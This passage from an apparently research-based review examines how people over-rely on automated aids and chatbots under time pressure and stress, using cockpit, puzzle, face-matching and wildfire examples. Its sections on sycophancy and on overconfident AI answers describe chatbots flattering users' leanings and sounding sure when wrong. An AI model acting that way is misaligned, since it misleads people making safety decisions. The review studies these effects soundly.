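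The same measurements support the critics on another point. In the first experiment, participants who accepted the wrong diagnosis had opened almost as many readings as those who rejected it, and 11 of the 18 who accepted it had none left to open. It would have been wrong to blame those 11 errors on a failure to check. It seems reasonable to use "complacency" only for a measured shortfall in checking, and to establish separately whether that shortfall caused a particular error.

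### Reliability and difficulty

In the second capsule experiment, some participants saw the aid make a mistake at the start of the session and others did not. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before the wrong one at the end. The table shows how many participants accepted that last diagnosis.

| Correct diagnoses beforehand | No earlier mistake | One earlier mistake |
|---|---|---|
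| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |

An earlier mistake by the aid reduced the share of participants who accepted its wrong diagnosis from about 20% to 4.5%. The number of correct diagnoses had no significant effect on that share. After one mistake, participants needed about 20 correct diagnoses to regain their initial trust in the aid. Even then they kept checking almost everything, which a questionnaire about trust would not have shown.

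Underestimating an aid's accuracy does not guarantee caution either. The aid in Skitka's first study gave correct recommendations 94% of the time. Participants estimated its accuracy at about 82% on average, but still followed most of its incorrect recommendations.

In *Decision-making efficiency with aided information*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2025) asked 36 students to judge whether shapes, some easy to classify and some hard, looked more like a circle or an ellipse. In two of the three sessions, an on-screen character suggested an answer. One character was right 82% of the time and the other 50%, no better than chance. Students answered more slowly with the 50% character than with no help, and wrong suggestions from either character also slowed them down. The suggestions did not make their processing more efficient overall, but they helped with the hard shapes.

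In a second experiment, Zhang and colleagues mixed aids of different reliability at random. The aid's general reliability then mattered less, and the correctness of each suggestion mattered more. Chatbot users face a harder version of this mixture, because good and bad answers come through the same interface with nothing to tell them apart.

The first experiment may also understate over-reliance. Zhang and colleagues excluded four of the 36 students, judging that they were not engaged in the task because they got fewer than half of the hard shapes right when the more reliable character was wrong. Some may have been bored, but the rule would also remove anyone who believed the character.

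Earlier studies reviewed by Zhang and colleagues suggest that people can do worse with an aid that is right less than about 70% to 75% of the time than with no aid. In one of these studies, people used an aid more when the experimenters labelled a task difficult, whatever its real difficulty, but relied more on themselves when the difficult tasks also carried higher rewards. Most residents would probably consider it difficult to predict whether a fire will reach a particular street, which would encourage them to defer, but the stakes might make them more inclined to judge for themselves. The type of question also matters. In Tsuchiya and Baba's 2026 study, participants kept a correct answer against wrong AI advice much more often in one prediction task than in the other.

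### From the control room to the phone

Parasuraman and colleagues saw monitoring decline after 20 minutes. That can happen to an operator who watches a system for hours, but not in a single exchange, and someone fleeing a fire may ask a chatbot only one question. Omission errors also depend on the user expecting the system to warn them, which fits a fire-alert app better than a chatbot that replies only when asked.

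Commission errors carry over more readily to chatbots. A chatbot user who receives a wrong recommendation and has access to evidence against it faces the same choice as participants in the second capsule experiment did when the aid gave its last diagnosis. Those participants trusted the aid because its earlier diagnoses had been correct. A chatbot user's confidence may come from months of help with recipes, translations and homework, which reveal little about how well the chatbot tracks a wildfire. If the capsule results apply, having once caught the chatbot in a clear mistake would lower that user's risk more than any number of good answers would raise it. But users often don't notice wrong answers to everyday questions, and only mistakes they notice would have this effect.

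Automation also changes the evidence people can check. In *Searching for coherence in a correspondence world*, Mosier (2009) argues that early pilots judged their position by looking outside, whereas pilots in modern cockpits must notice whether their displays agree with one another. She attributes many, perhaps most, errors of judgment in modern cockpits to crews not noticing that one display was inconsistent with the rest. Before an Airbus A320 crashed near Strasbourg, for example, the crew apparently meant to descend at an angle of 3.3 degrees, but the autopilot was in a different mode, in which the setting "−33" meant a descent of 3,300 feet per minute.

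A chatbot's reply doesn't come with gauges to check it against, so the woman at the edge of the hill town has to look for contradictions outside the phone, much as the early pilots did. Unlike a pilot in cloud, she can see the ridge and smell the smoke. But physical evidence doesn't always stop people from following wrong advice. Manzey and colleagues describe a simulator study in which pilots followed wrong advice about ice on the aircraft even though the aircraft's handling contradicted it.

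She also hasn't been told that the aid can be wrong or taught which readings would settle the matter, as nearly every participant in these experiments had. Smoke over a ridge is much more ambiguous than a gauge in the red, so a resident who does check may still not learn whether the chatbot is right. But she doesn't have to hold a joystick steady while she checks, and her own life is at stake, so she may check more carefully than a student in a laboratory. Some of these differences make her more likely to catch an error and others less likely. Nobody has measured their combined effect, so the error rates from cockpits and capsules can't serve as estimates for her.

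Slow emergencies are more like control-room work. During a flood that rises overnight, a family might ask an assistant for the river level every half hour while carrying furniture upstairs. After six reassuring answers that matched what they saw from the window, they have a reliable aid, a competing task and less reason each time to check the water themselves.

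## What time pressure and stress do to the use of advice

A family that stops checking the river after a chatbot gives six accurate answers may be acting sensibly. Following advice is a mistake only when the advice is worse than the evidence it replaces. People in a hurry read evidence less well, so they may have good reason to rely on a chatbot more than usual. It therefore helps to work out how much deference a situation warrants before looking at how much people show.

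### When deferring is right

Suppose that a street is either in danger or safe, that both are equally likely, and that a chatbot and a resident judge the matter independently. The chatbot is right 80% of the time, which means odds of 4 to 1. The resident, going by the smoke and the wind, is right 70% of the time, or 2.33 to 1. When they disagree, one of them must be right, and the odds that it is the chatbot are

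4 / 2.33 = 1.71 to 1,

or a probability of 63%. She does better by following the chatbot, although it will mislead her in more than a third of such disagreements.

If haste cuts her accuracy to 60%, her odds of being right fall to 1.5 to 1, and the chatbot is right in 73% of disagreements. She has more reason to defer, even though the chatbot is no better than before. So an experiment in which people follow advice more often under a time limit doesn't by itself show a bias.

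A strong cue reverses the result. If water coming under the door is a correct sign of danger 95% of the time, its odds are 19 to 1, and a chatbot that contradicts it is right in only 17% of cases. Haste barely weakens such a cue because it takes little time to interpret. Time pressure should therefore increase deference when the evidence is hard to read, such as haze over a ridge, but hardly change it when the evidence is clear.

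Other people's behaviour belongs in the same calculation. Suppose two families packing their cars were a correct sign of danger 65% of the time, independent of the resident's own reading. The combined odds in favour of danger would be 4.33 to 1, slightly more than the chatbot's 4 to 1. But the neighbours have probably reacted to the same smoke, so she would be counting some of the evidence twice. The chatbot may not be independent either. When two independent sources with accuracies of 80% and 70% agree, they are right 90% of the time. But if she has typed that the smoke looks far away and the chatbot merely builds on that, the chance that she is right stays at 70%.

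So far both kinds of error have counted as equally bad. Suppose instead that leaving costs 1 unit, in trouble and lost sleep, and that staying in a street the fire reaches costs 100. If leaving removes the danger, she should go whenever

probability of danger × 100 > 1,

which means whenever the chance of danger exceeds 1%. Say she puts it at 5% before asking. A message that it is safe to stay, from a source that is right 90% of the time in safe and dangerous streets alike, changes her estimate to

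(0.05 × 0.10) / (0.05 × 0.10 + 0.95 × 0.90) = 0.6%,

and she can stay. If the source is right only 80% of the time, the same message leaves a 1.3% chance of danger, and she should go even though the message is very probably true. The break-even accuracy is about 84%. If the smoke has already raised her estimate to 30%, the source would have to be right almost 98% of the time.

With these numbers, a message to leave cannot change a sensible decision, because 5% is already above the threshold for leaving. Only a "safe to stay" message can change it, and that message does the most harm when it is wrong. The numbers are invented, and leaving can do more harm than they assume. If driving out through smoke counts as 5 units of harm instead of 1, the threshold rises to 5%. A resident who believes a chatbot's all-clear can still be right to leave.

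### Reasoning puzzles with a chatbot at hand

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, tested people under a time limit with a real chatbot. They call it "cognitive surrender" when a person adopts an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny, in place of both intuition and deliberation. In cognitive offloading, by contrast, a person hands over part of the work, as with a calculator, but keeps thinking about the result. They note that surrender can be adaptive when the system really is better. Deference is broader than surrender, because it includes a resident who thinks carefully about the smoke and still decides to follow the chatbot.

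The participants answered seven questions from a version of the Cognitive Reflection Test, in which each question has a tempting wrong answer. For example, a torch and a battery cost $11 together, and the torch costs $10 more than the battery. The battery costs 50 cents, but many people answer $1. Participants could open a chat window with ChatGPT (GPT-4o) whenever they liked. Hidden instructions made it give the correct answer to about half the questions and the tempting wrong one to the rest, with a short explanation in either case.

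In Study 1, 359 people took the test in a laboratory, 121 of them without the chatbot. The other 238 opened the chat on slightly more than half of the questions. When they did, they followed its answer 92.7% of the time when it was right and 79.8% of the time when it was wrong. People without the chatbot got 45.8% of the questions right. Those who had it got 71.0% right when it was set to answer correctly and 31.5% when it was set to answer wrongly. People with the chatbot were more confident in their answers than people without it (77% compared with 65%). Those who had faced more wrong answers from it were not reliably less confident.

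The 79.8% figure probably overstates how many people the chatbot misled. Its wrong answer was always the tempting one, and people working alone missed more than half of the questions, presumably often by giving that answer. Shaw and Nave did not record people's answers before the advice, so they could not count how many gave up a correct one. The drop in accuracy from 45.8% to 31.5% is a better measure of the harm. The 31.5% is an average that includes people who had access to the chat but did not open it.

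Study 2 added the time limit. Of its 485 participants, 228 had a 30-second countdown for each question and 257 had as long as they wanted. Everyone could use the chatbot on all but one question, which tested unaided performance.

| Measure | No limit | 30 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers without the chatbot | 46.9% | 32.6% |
| Questions on which participants opened the chat | 53.9% | 49.9% |
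| Correct advice followed | 80.3% | 67.4% |
| Wrong advice followed | 74.6% | 72.3% |

People reasoned much worse on their own under the 30-second limit, but they followed wrong advice about as often as they did without it. They also did not turn to the chatbot more often, perhaps because typing a question and reading the reply took time from the same 30 seconds. There was no reliable evidence that the limit changed how well they told good advice from bad.

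Among participants who opened the chat at least twice, accuracy depended on whether the chatbot was right. Without a time limit, they got 80.0% right when the chatbot was right and 20.4% when it was wrong. With the limit, those figures fell to 71.3% and 12.1%. Accuracy among participants who used it once or never fell from 51.5% to 34.0% with the limit. Participants chose how much to use the chatbot, so the two groups may have differed in other ways, but correct advice seems to have prevented much of the loss of accuracy under time pressure.

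Under the time limit, copying the chatbot was defensible. The chatbot was right about half the time, so someone who copied every answer would have scored about 50%, compared with 32.6% for people working alone. But participants had no way of knowing how often it was right, and anyone who could tell its right answers from its wrong ones would have scored much higher.

When Shaw and Nave pooled their three studies, they did find more surrender under the time limit. On questions where participants had consulted the chatbot and it was wrong, the odds that they copied its answer rather than correctly overriding it were about three times as high with the limit (odds ratio 3.19, 95% confidence interval 1.03 to 9.88).

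The time limit left participants almost as willing to reject the chatbot's wrong answer but much less able to find the right one. Participants under the limit copied the wrong answer about 80% of the time, only about four percentage points more than without the limit. The share who rejected it and found the right answer fell by about 12 points, to 6.2%, and the share who rejected it and still got the question wrong rose by about 8 points, to 13.8%. Shaw and Nave treated running out of time as a wrong answer, which may account for some of that last group.

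How much that inability matters in an emergency depends on the advice. A resident who doubts an all-clear can leave without having to work anything out, but a hotel guest who doubts a recommended staircase has to find another way out, which is harder in a hurry.

Study 3 tested whether motivation and feedback would help. Of 450 online participants, 238 earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned at once whether each answer was right. They rejected wrong advice 42.3% of the time, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, and followed correct advice slightly more often. Even so, they got 45.5% of the questions right when the chatbot was set to give wrong advice, compared with 64.2% on the question they answered without it.

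The money and the feedback came together, so their effects cannot be separated. Feedback seems the more likely cause, since participants in the space-capsule experiments by Manzey and colleagues became much more careful after seeing the aid fail once. People in an emergency have plenty of motivation but rarely get feedback. A resident who is told it is "safe to stay" learns whether that was correct only when the fire arrives or burns out.

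In Study 1, participants who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and those who scored higher on a two-minute reasoning test were less likely to. In Study 2, the time limit did not significantly change the link between trust and following the chatbot's advice.

### Matching faces and treating aliens

In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) showed 129 people pairs of photographs and asked whether both showed the same person. The photographs disappeared after two, five or ten seconds. The researchers recorded each participant's first answer, showed them the answer of a simulated face-recognition system, and then asked for a final answer without showing the photographs again. They told participants, truthfully, that the system was right 92.3% of the time.

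The first-answer figures below are derived from the averages that Hua and colleagues report. The last column shows the drop in accuracy from first to final answers when the system was wrong, as a share of first-answer accuracy.

| Viewing time | First answers right | Final answers right | Answers changed | Drop when the system was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 62.8% | 77.6% | 17.7% | 44.4% |
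| 5 seconds | 65.5% | 79.3% | 17.0% | 45.3% |
| 10 seconds | 67.6% | 79.8% | 14.8% | 31.1% |

People changed their answers more often when they had seen the photographs for less time. Most of that increase could have come from worse first answers, which disagreed with an accurate system more often. Participants got about 37% of their first answers wrong after two seconds and 32% after ten, a relative increase of about 15%. They changed their answers about 20% more often, so they may have been only slightly more willing to change an answer when the system disagreed.

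The system's errors led people in every condition to give up correct answers. They appear to have done so more after two or five seconds than after ten, but the difference was not statistically significant. The system made only two errors in each condition, so the experiment could easily have missed a real effect. An earlier experiment by the same team, with easier faces, showed the expected pattern, but the difference was again not significant.

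The participants' larger problem was deferring too little. Accepting every verdict would have made them right 92.3% of the time, but their average accuracy was below 80% in all three conditions. They changed their answer to match a correct verdict 1,513 times and a wrong one 138 times. Whether they switched depended much more on their own confidence than on whether the system was right. Those who said they were guessing switched on 30% of trials when it was right and 33% when it was wrong, compared with 6.7% in both cases for those who had answered "definitely".

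*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments in which participants played doctors treating aliens, using a list of rules to work out the best medicine for each set of symptoms. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, an inferior but workable one 20% of the time, and a wrong one 20% of the time. Swaroop and colleagues measured over-reliance as the share of inferior or wrong recommendations that participants repeated. Some participants saw the recommendation along with the question, and others saw it after giving a first answer. Time pressure came from a clock for the whole session and a 60-second countdown for each patient. The countdown turned red at zero but did not cut anyone off.

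In the first experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute blocks with and without the clocks. When the recommendation appeared with the question, over-reliance was 51% without the clocks and 56% with them, but the difference was not significant. However, people who had worked with the clocks kept working quickly after the clocks disappeared, which made the two conditions harder to compare.

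The second experiment avoided this by having each of its 316 participants work either with the clocks throughout or without them. When recommendations came with the question, over-reliance was 41% without the clocks and 59% with them (p = 0.008). When recommendations came after a participant's first answer, it was 36% without the clocks and 44% with them, an increase that Swaroop and colleagues call marginal.

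The hurried participants lost little by deferring. People who worked alone scored 66% without time pressure and 51% with it, counting an inferior medicine as half right. Those who saw the recommendation at the start scored 77% and 74%, and time pressure cut their time per patient from 76 seconds to 41. The time saved is worth the small loss of accuracy in a clinic, where errors average out over hundreds of patients. But a resident deciding whether to flee makes the decision once, and one of the two possible errors is far more harmful than the other.

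Haste persisted in the first experiment. If the same happens outside the laboratory, a resident who rushes through the first minutes after an alarm may keep taking the assistant's word even after she learns that she has an hour. In both experiments, people who over-relied more in the first half of the session also tended to do so in the second.

### Luggage scanners and drones

Older experiments with simpler aids also found more deference under time pressure. In *Automation Dependency Under Time Pressure* (Rice, Keller and colleagues, 2009), people searched for targets in a simulated drone task with an automated aid. Those under time pressure depended on the aid more, which improved their results when the aid was highly reliable and worsened them when it was not.

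*Human-Automation Performance* experiments from the same line of research suggest why hurrying could help.

*Human-Automation Performance Under Time Pressure Has Limited Benefits* (2013) describes an earlier finding by Rice and Keller that operators with enough time tended to ignore a highly reliable aid and did worse than the aid would have done alone. Operators in a hurry complied with the aid and matched or exceeded its performance. The 2013 experiment found that complying in a hurry helped less when targets were easy to spot, which makes sense if people could already find those targets themselves.

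*The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025) describes a 2024 experiment by Tatasciore and Loft in which participants accepted or rejected automated advice about which unmanned vehicles to use for missions. Participants caught fewer of the automation's errors with 12 seconds to decide than with 25.

A luggage-screening experiment found no such effect. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images, with either five or ten seconds per bag. Participants used a mouse to view a small part of the image at a time, so the computer could record how much they searched. For half of the bags, an aid that was right 85% of the time first indicated whether the bag contained a weapon.

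Participants were right 90.4% of the time when they had ten seconds and 83.7% when they had five, but the shorter limit did not make them rely more on the aid. With the aid, they stopped searching bags without weapons sooner. Overall, they were slightly less accurate with the aid (86.3%) than without it (88.3%).

Ignoring the aid was often the right choice. If a person who is right 88.3% of the time disagrees with an independent aid that is right 85% of the time, the aid is right in only about 43% of those disagreements. Rieger and colleagues likewise suggest that their participants benefited from not depending too much on the aid. They add that earlier experiments used much stronger time pressure, which may have forced people to depend on the automation.

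### Why the experiments disagree

The table compares the main experiments on three points that could explain their different results. It leaves out the first alien experiment, where the effect of time pressure carried over into the blocks without it.

| Experiment | Shorter and longer limits | How often the advice was right | When it appeared | Effect of the shorter limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shaw and Nave, Study 2 | 30 seconds; none | About 50% | On request | Wrong advice followed 72% of the time, compared with 75% |
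| Hua and colleagues | 2 seconds; 10 seconds | 92% | After a first answer | No significant rise in accepted errors |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | 60 seconds, not enforced; none | 60% | With the question | Over-reliance of 59%, compared with 41% |
| Swaroop and colleagues, second experiment | 60 seconds, not enforced; none | 60% | After a first answer | Over-reliance of 44%, compared with 36% (marginal) |
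| Rieger and colleagues | 5 seconds; 10 seconds | 85% | Before the search | No sign of greater dependence |

The same time limit can be strict for one task and loose for another. People who are not in a hurry usually take five or six seconds to compare two unfamiliar faces, so ten seconds puts them under no real pressure, whereas the alien puzzles took over a minute. The effect of a deadline depends on which checks it rules out. A resident with one minute can look out of the window but probably can't find the official fire map and ring a neighbour as well, while a resident with ten minutes can do all three.

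The task also determines how much people can gain from advice. Hurried participants had good reason to use a face-recognition system that was far better than they were, but little reason to use a luggage aid that was slightly worse. The alien puzzles required slow, laborious reasoning, but people could simply copy the recommendation, which made deferring attractive when time was short.

The effect of time pressure also depends on whether people see the advice before or after they answer. People who see it first can save time by not forming their own opinion, while people who have already answered need time to change their minds. Swaroop and colleagues report that, in work by Cao and colleagues, giving people less time to examine a problem before answering did not consistently increase their reliance on the AI. Giving them less time to reconsider after seeing its recommendation usually reduced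 that reliance. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), which tested AI support for emergency clinicians, also cites earlier evidence that people accepted AI recommendations more often when they had longer to decide.

A deadline could therefore have opposite effects on two neighbours who read the same message. One checks the phone at the first smell of smoke and takes "safe to stay" as a starting point. The other has already decided to leave and drives off after glancing at the message. An assistant might also reduce over-reliance on its advice by asking people what they can see before it answers.

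Results also depend on what researchers measure. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in tissue images, first alone and two weeks later with an AI's estimate. In about 7% of cases, the experts gave up an accurate first assessment for an inaccurate AI one. Time pressure did not make this more common, but it made the resulting errors larger. It also led the experts to give the AI's estimate more weight, almost as much as their own first estimate.

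Rosbach and colleagues call this pull towards the AI's estimate anchoring, a bias in which an initial piece of information has too much influence. But they also note that it is generally rational to give independent, well-intentioned advice a weight of about 50%, and that people typically give it only about 30%. By that standard, the pathologists used the advice sensibly on average, with or without time pressure, and their problem was that some of the estimates were wrong.

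Time pressure may also affect how often people consult an aid. Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues had people match missiles to missions in a planning simulation and tightened the schedule towards the end. Participants used the automation significantly more often under time pressure, but their problem-solving strategies did not change significantly. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, by contrast, the time limit did not increase use of the chatbot. The planning tool may have saved time, whereas a chatbot user has to write a question and read the answer. An assistant that works by voice or is already open would reduce that effort.

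### Deadlines and acute stress

All of these experiments varied the time available. Time pressure is different from acute stress, the bodily and mental response to threat, and people can experience either without the other. Someone racing a clock to finish a crossword may feel only pleasantly excited, while a family in a storm cellar may be frightened for hours without having to decide anything quickly. The woman in the wildfire case may face both at once, but an experiment with a countdown reproduces only the time pressure.

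Psychologists can reliably induce stress in a laboratory. In *Stress Effects on Mood, HPA Axis, and Autonomic Response*, Giles, Mahoney and colleagues (2014) compared three methods, which used public speaking, cold water and mental arithmetic. Researchers can check that the procedure worked by measuring heart rate or the stress hormone cortisol, instead of assuming that a time limit made people anxious.

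Results on decision-making under induced stress are mixed. *Trait Anxiety Leads to “Better” Performance* confirmed the stress with measurements of cortisol, heart rate and blood pressure, and found that it impaired decisions under uncertainty. Stressed participants neglected long-term rewards and adjusted less well to risk. People who were generally more anxious may have coped better when the odds were unclear. *Acute stress does not affect economic behavior in the experimental laboratory* reports no effect on six aspects of individual decision-making drawn from economic theory. Both papers concern people's own choices, so they are only indirect evidence of how a frightened person would treat a chatbot's advice.

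*Stress and Motivation on Reliance Decisions With Automation* (2023) argues that high stress leads people to decide by intuition instead of deliberation, and that they may then rely on automation when they shouldn't. It cites Rice and Keller's experiment in support, but that experiment varied time pressure, not stress. The argument is plausible, but it assumes that stress and time pressure affect people's use of advice in the same way.

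Even if stress makes people more intuitive, their intuition could lead them either to follow a chatbot's advice or to ignore it. Someone whose first impulse on smelling smoke is to run may leave before finishing the chatbot's reply, while someone who habitually looks things up on a phone may accept the reply without question. Swaroop and colleagues review evidence that stress under time pressure can narrow perception and reduce vigilance and working memory. Whether that narrowing protects or endangers a person would depend on whether they were watching the fire or the screen.

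An experiment could separate the effects of stress and time pressure by assigning each participant to a stressful procedure, a deadline, both, or neither. All participants would receive the same mix of correct and incorrect advice. The researchers would need to record each person's first answer and what they looked at before giving their final one, since people under stress might accept as many errors as people under a deadline, but for a different reason.

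### Puzzles involve no danger

Timed puzzles put people under a deadline but not in danger. Shaw and Nave's participants risked a wrong answer, and Swaroop and colleagues list their study's non-critical setting as a limitation. Fear of death might make people check advice more carefully than a 20-cent bonus does, or it might make them follow any instruction they get. Mock fires are somewhat closer to a real emergency, though participants are still safe.

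*How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) raised the stakes in an experiment where people tried to spot fake hotel reviews with advice from an AI. Some could earn a bonus for correct answers, some lost money for wrong ones, and some earned a bonus only if they answered within a time limit. Pressure made people's use of the advice more appropriate in some conditions and less appropriate in others.

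In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), participants with more at stake tended to be worse at keeping a correct answer when the AI was wrong. This trend was not a firm result, but it casts some doubt on the idea that people judge advice better simply because the outcome matters. It also suggests that feedback may have helped more than money in Shaw and Nave's third study. Participants who took longer to decide resisted wrong advice better but also rejected more correct advice.

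Salatino and colleagues asked 36 cadets and officers at the Royal Military Academy in Brussels to play the role of drone operators and decide whether to attack, sometimes at the risk of killing civilians. Participants had either 4 or 15 seconds to decide, and received AI recommendations in some blocks of the task. The researchers report no significant effect of either the time limit or the AI on how often participants attacked.

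Participants felt less responsible for their decisions when they had the AI. On a scale from −100 to 100, their average rating was 69.1 with it and 75.2 without it. The shorter time limit also lowered the average, from 73.3 to 70.8. These changes are small but could matter, because the airline pilots who felt more accountable in Mosier and colleagues' study also checked more and made fewer errors. Salatino and colleagues analysed how often participants attacked, not how often they agreed with the AI, so their results cannot show whether people who felt less responsible were more likely to follow bad advice.

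## How a chatbot's wording and timing affect whether it is followed

Developers can change what a chatbot writes during a wildfire and when it writes it. Unlike a smoke alarm or an exit sign, which gives everyone the same signal, a chatbot gives reasons, and its reply depends on how the user words the question. For example, "Can I wait until morning?" and "Should I get out now?" may bring different answers about the same fire.

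An alarm sounds because a sensor in the building has detected something, but a chatbot usually has no sensor at the scene and depends on the user's description and what it can find online. Its reply can be just as fluent when that information is wrong or out of date.

### Expressed confidence

The first few words of an answer can largely determine whether people use it. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an AI's answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% when it opened with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 96% when it opened with "I am certain it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgments per phrase, but the gap between 4% and 96% is too wide to be chance.

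People still relied on the answer 68% of the time when it opened with "I would answer it's", which expresses no particular certainty. A chatbot therefore doesn't need to sound certain to be believed, as long as it doesn't express doubt.

Hedges may also work better in the first person. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) describes earlier evidence that "I'm not sure, but..." reduced reliance on wrong answers, while the impersonal "there is an uncertainty, but..." was less effective. But hedging helps only if the chatbot hedges more when it is wrong, and Villavicencio and colleagues note that language models are often overconfident about their incorrect answers.

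### Losing "I don't know"

*AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, July 2026) reports five experiments on how people respond to questions they can't answer when an AI's answer is available. The 3,132 participants were asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a cartoon turtle, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose details that the AI, Step 3.5 Flash, nearly always got wrong. In four experiments participants could ask for its answer, and in Study 4 the answer appeared automatically. The table shows the share of questions they declined to answer.

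| Experiment | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Study 1a | 36% | 6% |
| Study 1b | 44% | 3% |
| Study 2, no money at stake | 17% | 1% |
| Study 2, money at stake | 21% | 2% |
| Study 3, no money at stake | 32% | 2% |
| Study 3, money at stake | 41% | 8% |
| Study 4, no money at stake | 35% | 1% |
| Study 4, money at stake | 39% | 7% |

With no money at stake, participants without the AI got 27.5% of the questions right and those with it got 9.2%. The AI group attempted more questions but got fewer right, so the advice must have replaced some correct answers as well as leading participants to answer questions they would otherwise have skipped. In Study 2, average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9 out of 100.

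When money was at stake, participants gained 10 cents for a correct answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and lost nothing by declining to answer. In Study 3, those without the AI got about 27% right and 32% wrong, an average loss of half a cent per question. Those with the AI got 16% right and 76% wrong, an average loss of 6 cents. The stakes made people ask for the AI's answer less often (4.53 times out of six instead of 5.27) and answer slightly more questions correctly. Money combined with feedback had also made Shaw and Nave's participants reject more wrong advice.

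Participants had no particular reason to expect the AI to be so bad at these questions, and those who had found AI reliable elsewhere could reasonably have followed it. Marcoccia and colleagues note that newer models often answered several of the questions correctly. Their experiments therefore show how people respond to a wrong answer, but not how often they will get one. The experiments also don't show whether people would stop answering "I don't know" as readily if the advice were usually right.

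A resident who isn't sure whether a fire will reach her street may keep looking for information or leave as a precaution. As the earlier calculation showed, leaving can be the right choice even when danger is unlikely. A wrong all-clear removes the doubt that would have made her leave. Study 4 suggests this can happen even if she never consults a chatbot, for example if an AI summary appears above the official fire map in her search results.

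### Explanations and sources

*AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews evidence that explanations can lead people to accept more recommendations, including incorrect ones. It also cites five studies, with 731 participants in total, in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the answer took less effort than working it out alone.

That condition suggests that reasons are useful in an emergency when people can check them quickly. If an assistant writes that the wind is carrying the fire east, away from the house, the woman in the wildfire case can look at which way the smoke is drifting. If it writes that a computer model gives her district a low risk of spread, she has no quick way to check, and the explanation can only make the answer sound better informed.

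Links to sources seem more promising. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), Kim and colleagues found that sources reduced reliance on incorrect answers and increased it on correct ones. But *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports that participants clicked on at least one source only 22–28% of the time, and suggests that much of the benefit came from how credible the sources looked rather than from what people read in them. The researchers had vetted the sources for accuracy, but a link to a fire service page last updated an hour ago would look just as credible.

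### Agreeing with the user

Chatbots tend to flatter users and favour what users already think, which researchers call sycophancy. A resident who would rather stay might therefore receive mostly reasons to stay. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, tested whether this pushes people further towards the choice they already favoured. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, which included investing money, forecasting share prices and sharing money with a stranger. Participants first indicated which way they were leaning, then chatted with an ordinary chatbot, one instructed to be more sycophantic, or none, and then made a final choice.

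The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Yet it brought the choices of people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann surveyed 249 researchers, 82.3% of whom had predicted that it would drive those choices apart. The more sycophantic chatbot weakened this convergence but did not push people further apart than having no chat.

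Conlon and Schwardmann's explanation is that users expect some flattery and discount it but still learn from the facts and counterarguments in the reply. In tasks with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot improved accuracy slightly. Participants who used AI less than weekly moved less towards the other side, which fits the idea that people have to learn how much flattery to expect.

This is fairly reassuring about slanted arguments but less informative about false premises. The chatbot in the experiment had the rules of each task, whereas an assistant asked "the fire is on the far side of the river, so I can stay, right?" may have no way to check where the fire is. Even a chatbot that lists several reasons to leave could get the answer wrong if it accepts the premise.

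### Tone, trust and behaviour

A formal tone seems to make a chatbot more credible but less likeable. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Tailoring Generative AI Chatbots for Multiethnic Communities in Disaster Preparedness Communication*, had 441 Florida residents ask a chatbot how to prepare for a hurricane. In their statistical model, a formal tone lowered ratings of friendliness by 1.00 point on a seven-point scale and directly raised ratings of credibility by 0.58. But residents also found a friendlier chatbot more credible, by 0.45 points for each point of friendliness. The overall effect of formality on credibility was therefore

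0.58 − (1.00 × 0.45) = 0.13,

which is very small. The residents had weeks to prepare for an imaginary storm, and the study measured their perceptions and intentions.

Tsuchiya and Baba measured how often participants followed AI advisers, and gave some participants advisers with photographs of faces, human names and a conversational style. These participants did not follow their advisers significantly more or less often than participants with plain ones, and their predictions were no more or less accurate.

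People can think highly of a chatbot without acting differently, as Maier, Wong and colleagues showed in a November 2026 experiment, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*. Of the 572 participants, some acted as advisers, and the others decided how to split a possible £97 lottery prize between themselves and a malaria charity. Before deciding, they had a live text chat with ChatGPT-5.5 or another participant, or received no advice. They rated the chatbot as much more rational, trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, but also more sycophantic. The average donation was £25.80 after talking to the chatbot, £28.30 after talking to a person and £30.40 with no advice, and none of these differences was statistically significant.

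The result does not show that chatbot advice has no effect. The chatbot's suggested amounts and the human advisers' both averaged about £36, so the experiment could not show which source people would follow if the two disagreed. The evidence that the chatbot made no difference compared with no advice was also weak.

The contrast with the film experiments probably has more to do with the question than with the adviser. People deciding how much to give to charity could consult their own values, and their first choice strongly predicted their final one. People who didn't know the colour of a turtle had little basis for rejecting advice. An emergency involves both kinds of question. Most residents can't work out alone whether the fire will reach a street, so a chatbot may have a lot of influence over what they conclude. But they may hardly listen to it about whether to leave without the dog,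 since they can consult their own values on that.

### Several AI systems in agreement

A cautious user might put the same question to several chatbots. Tsuchiya and Baba tested something similar by giving 348 participants advice from one, three or five AIs. Some participants did the income or reoffending task described earlier, and others predicted whether someone on a speed date would want to meet their partner again. The AIs were simple statistical models, and a language model wrote their explanations.

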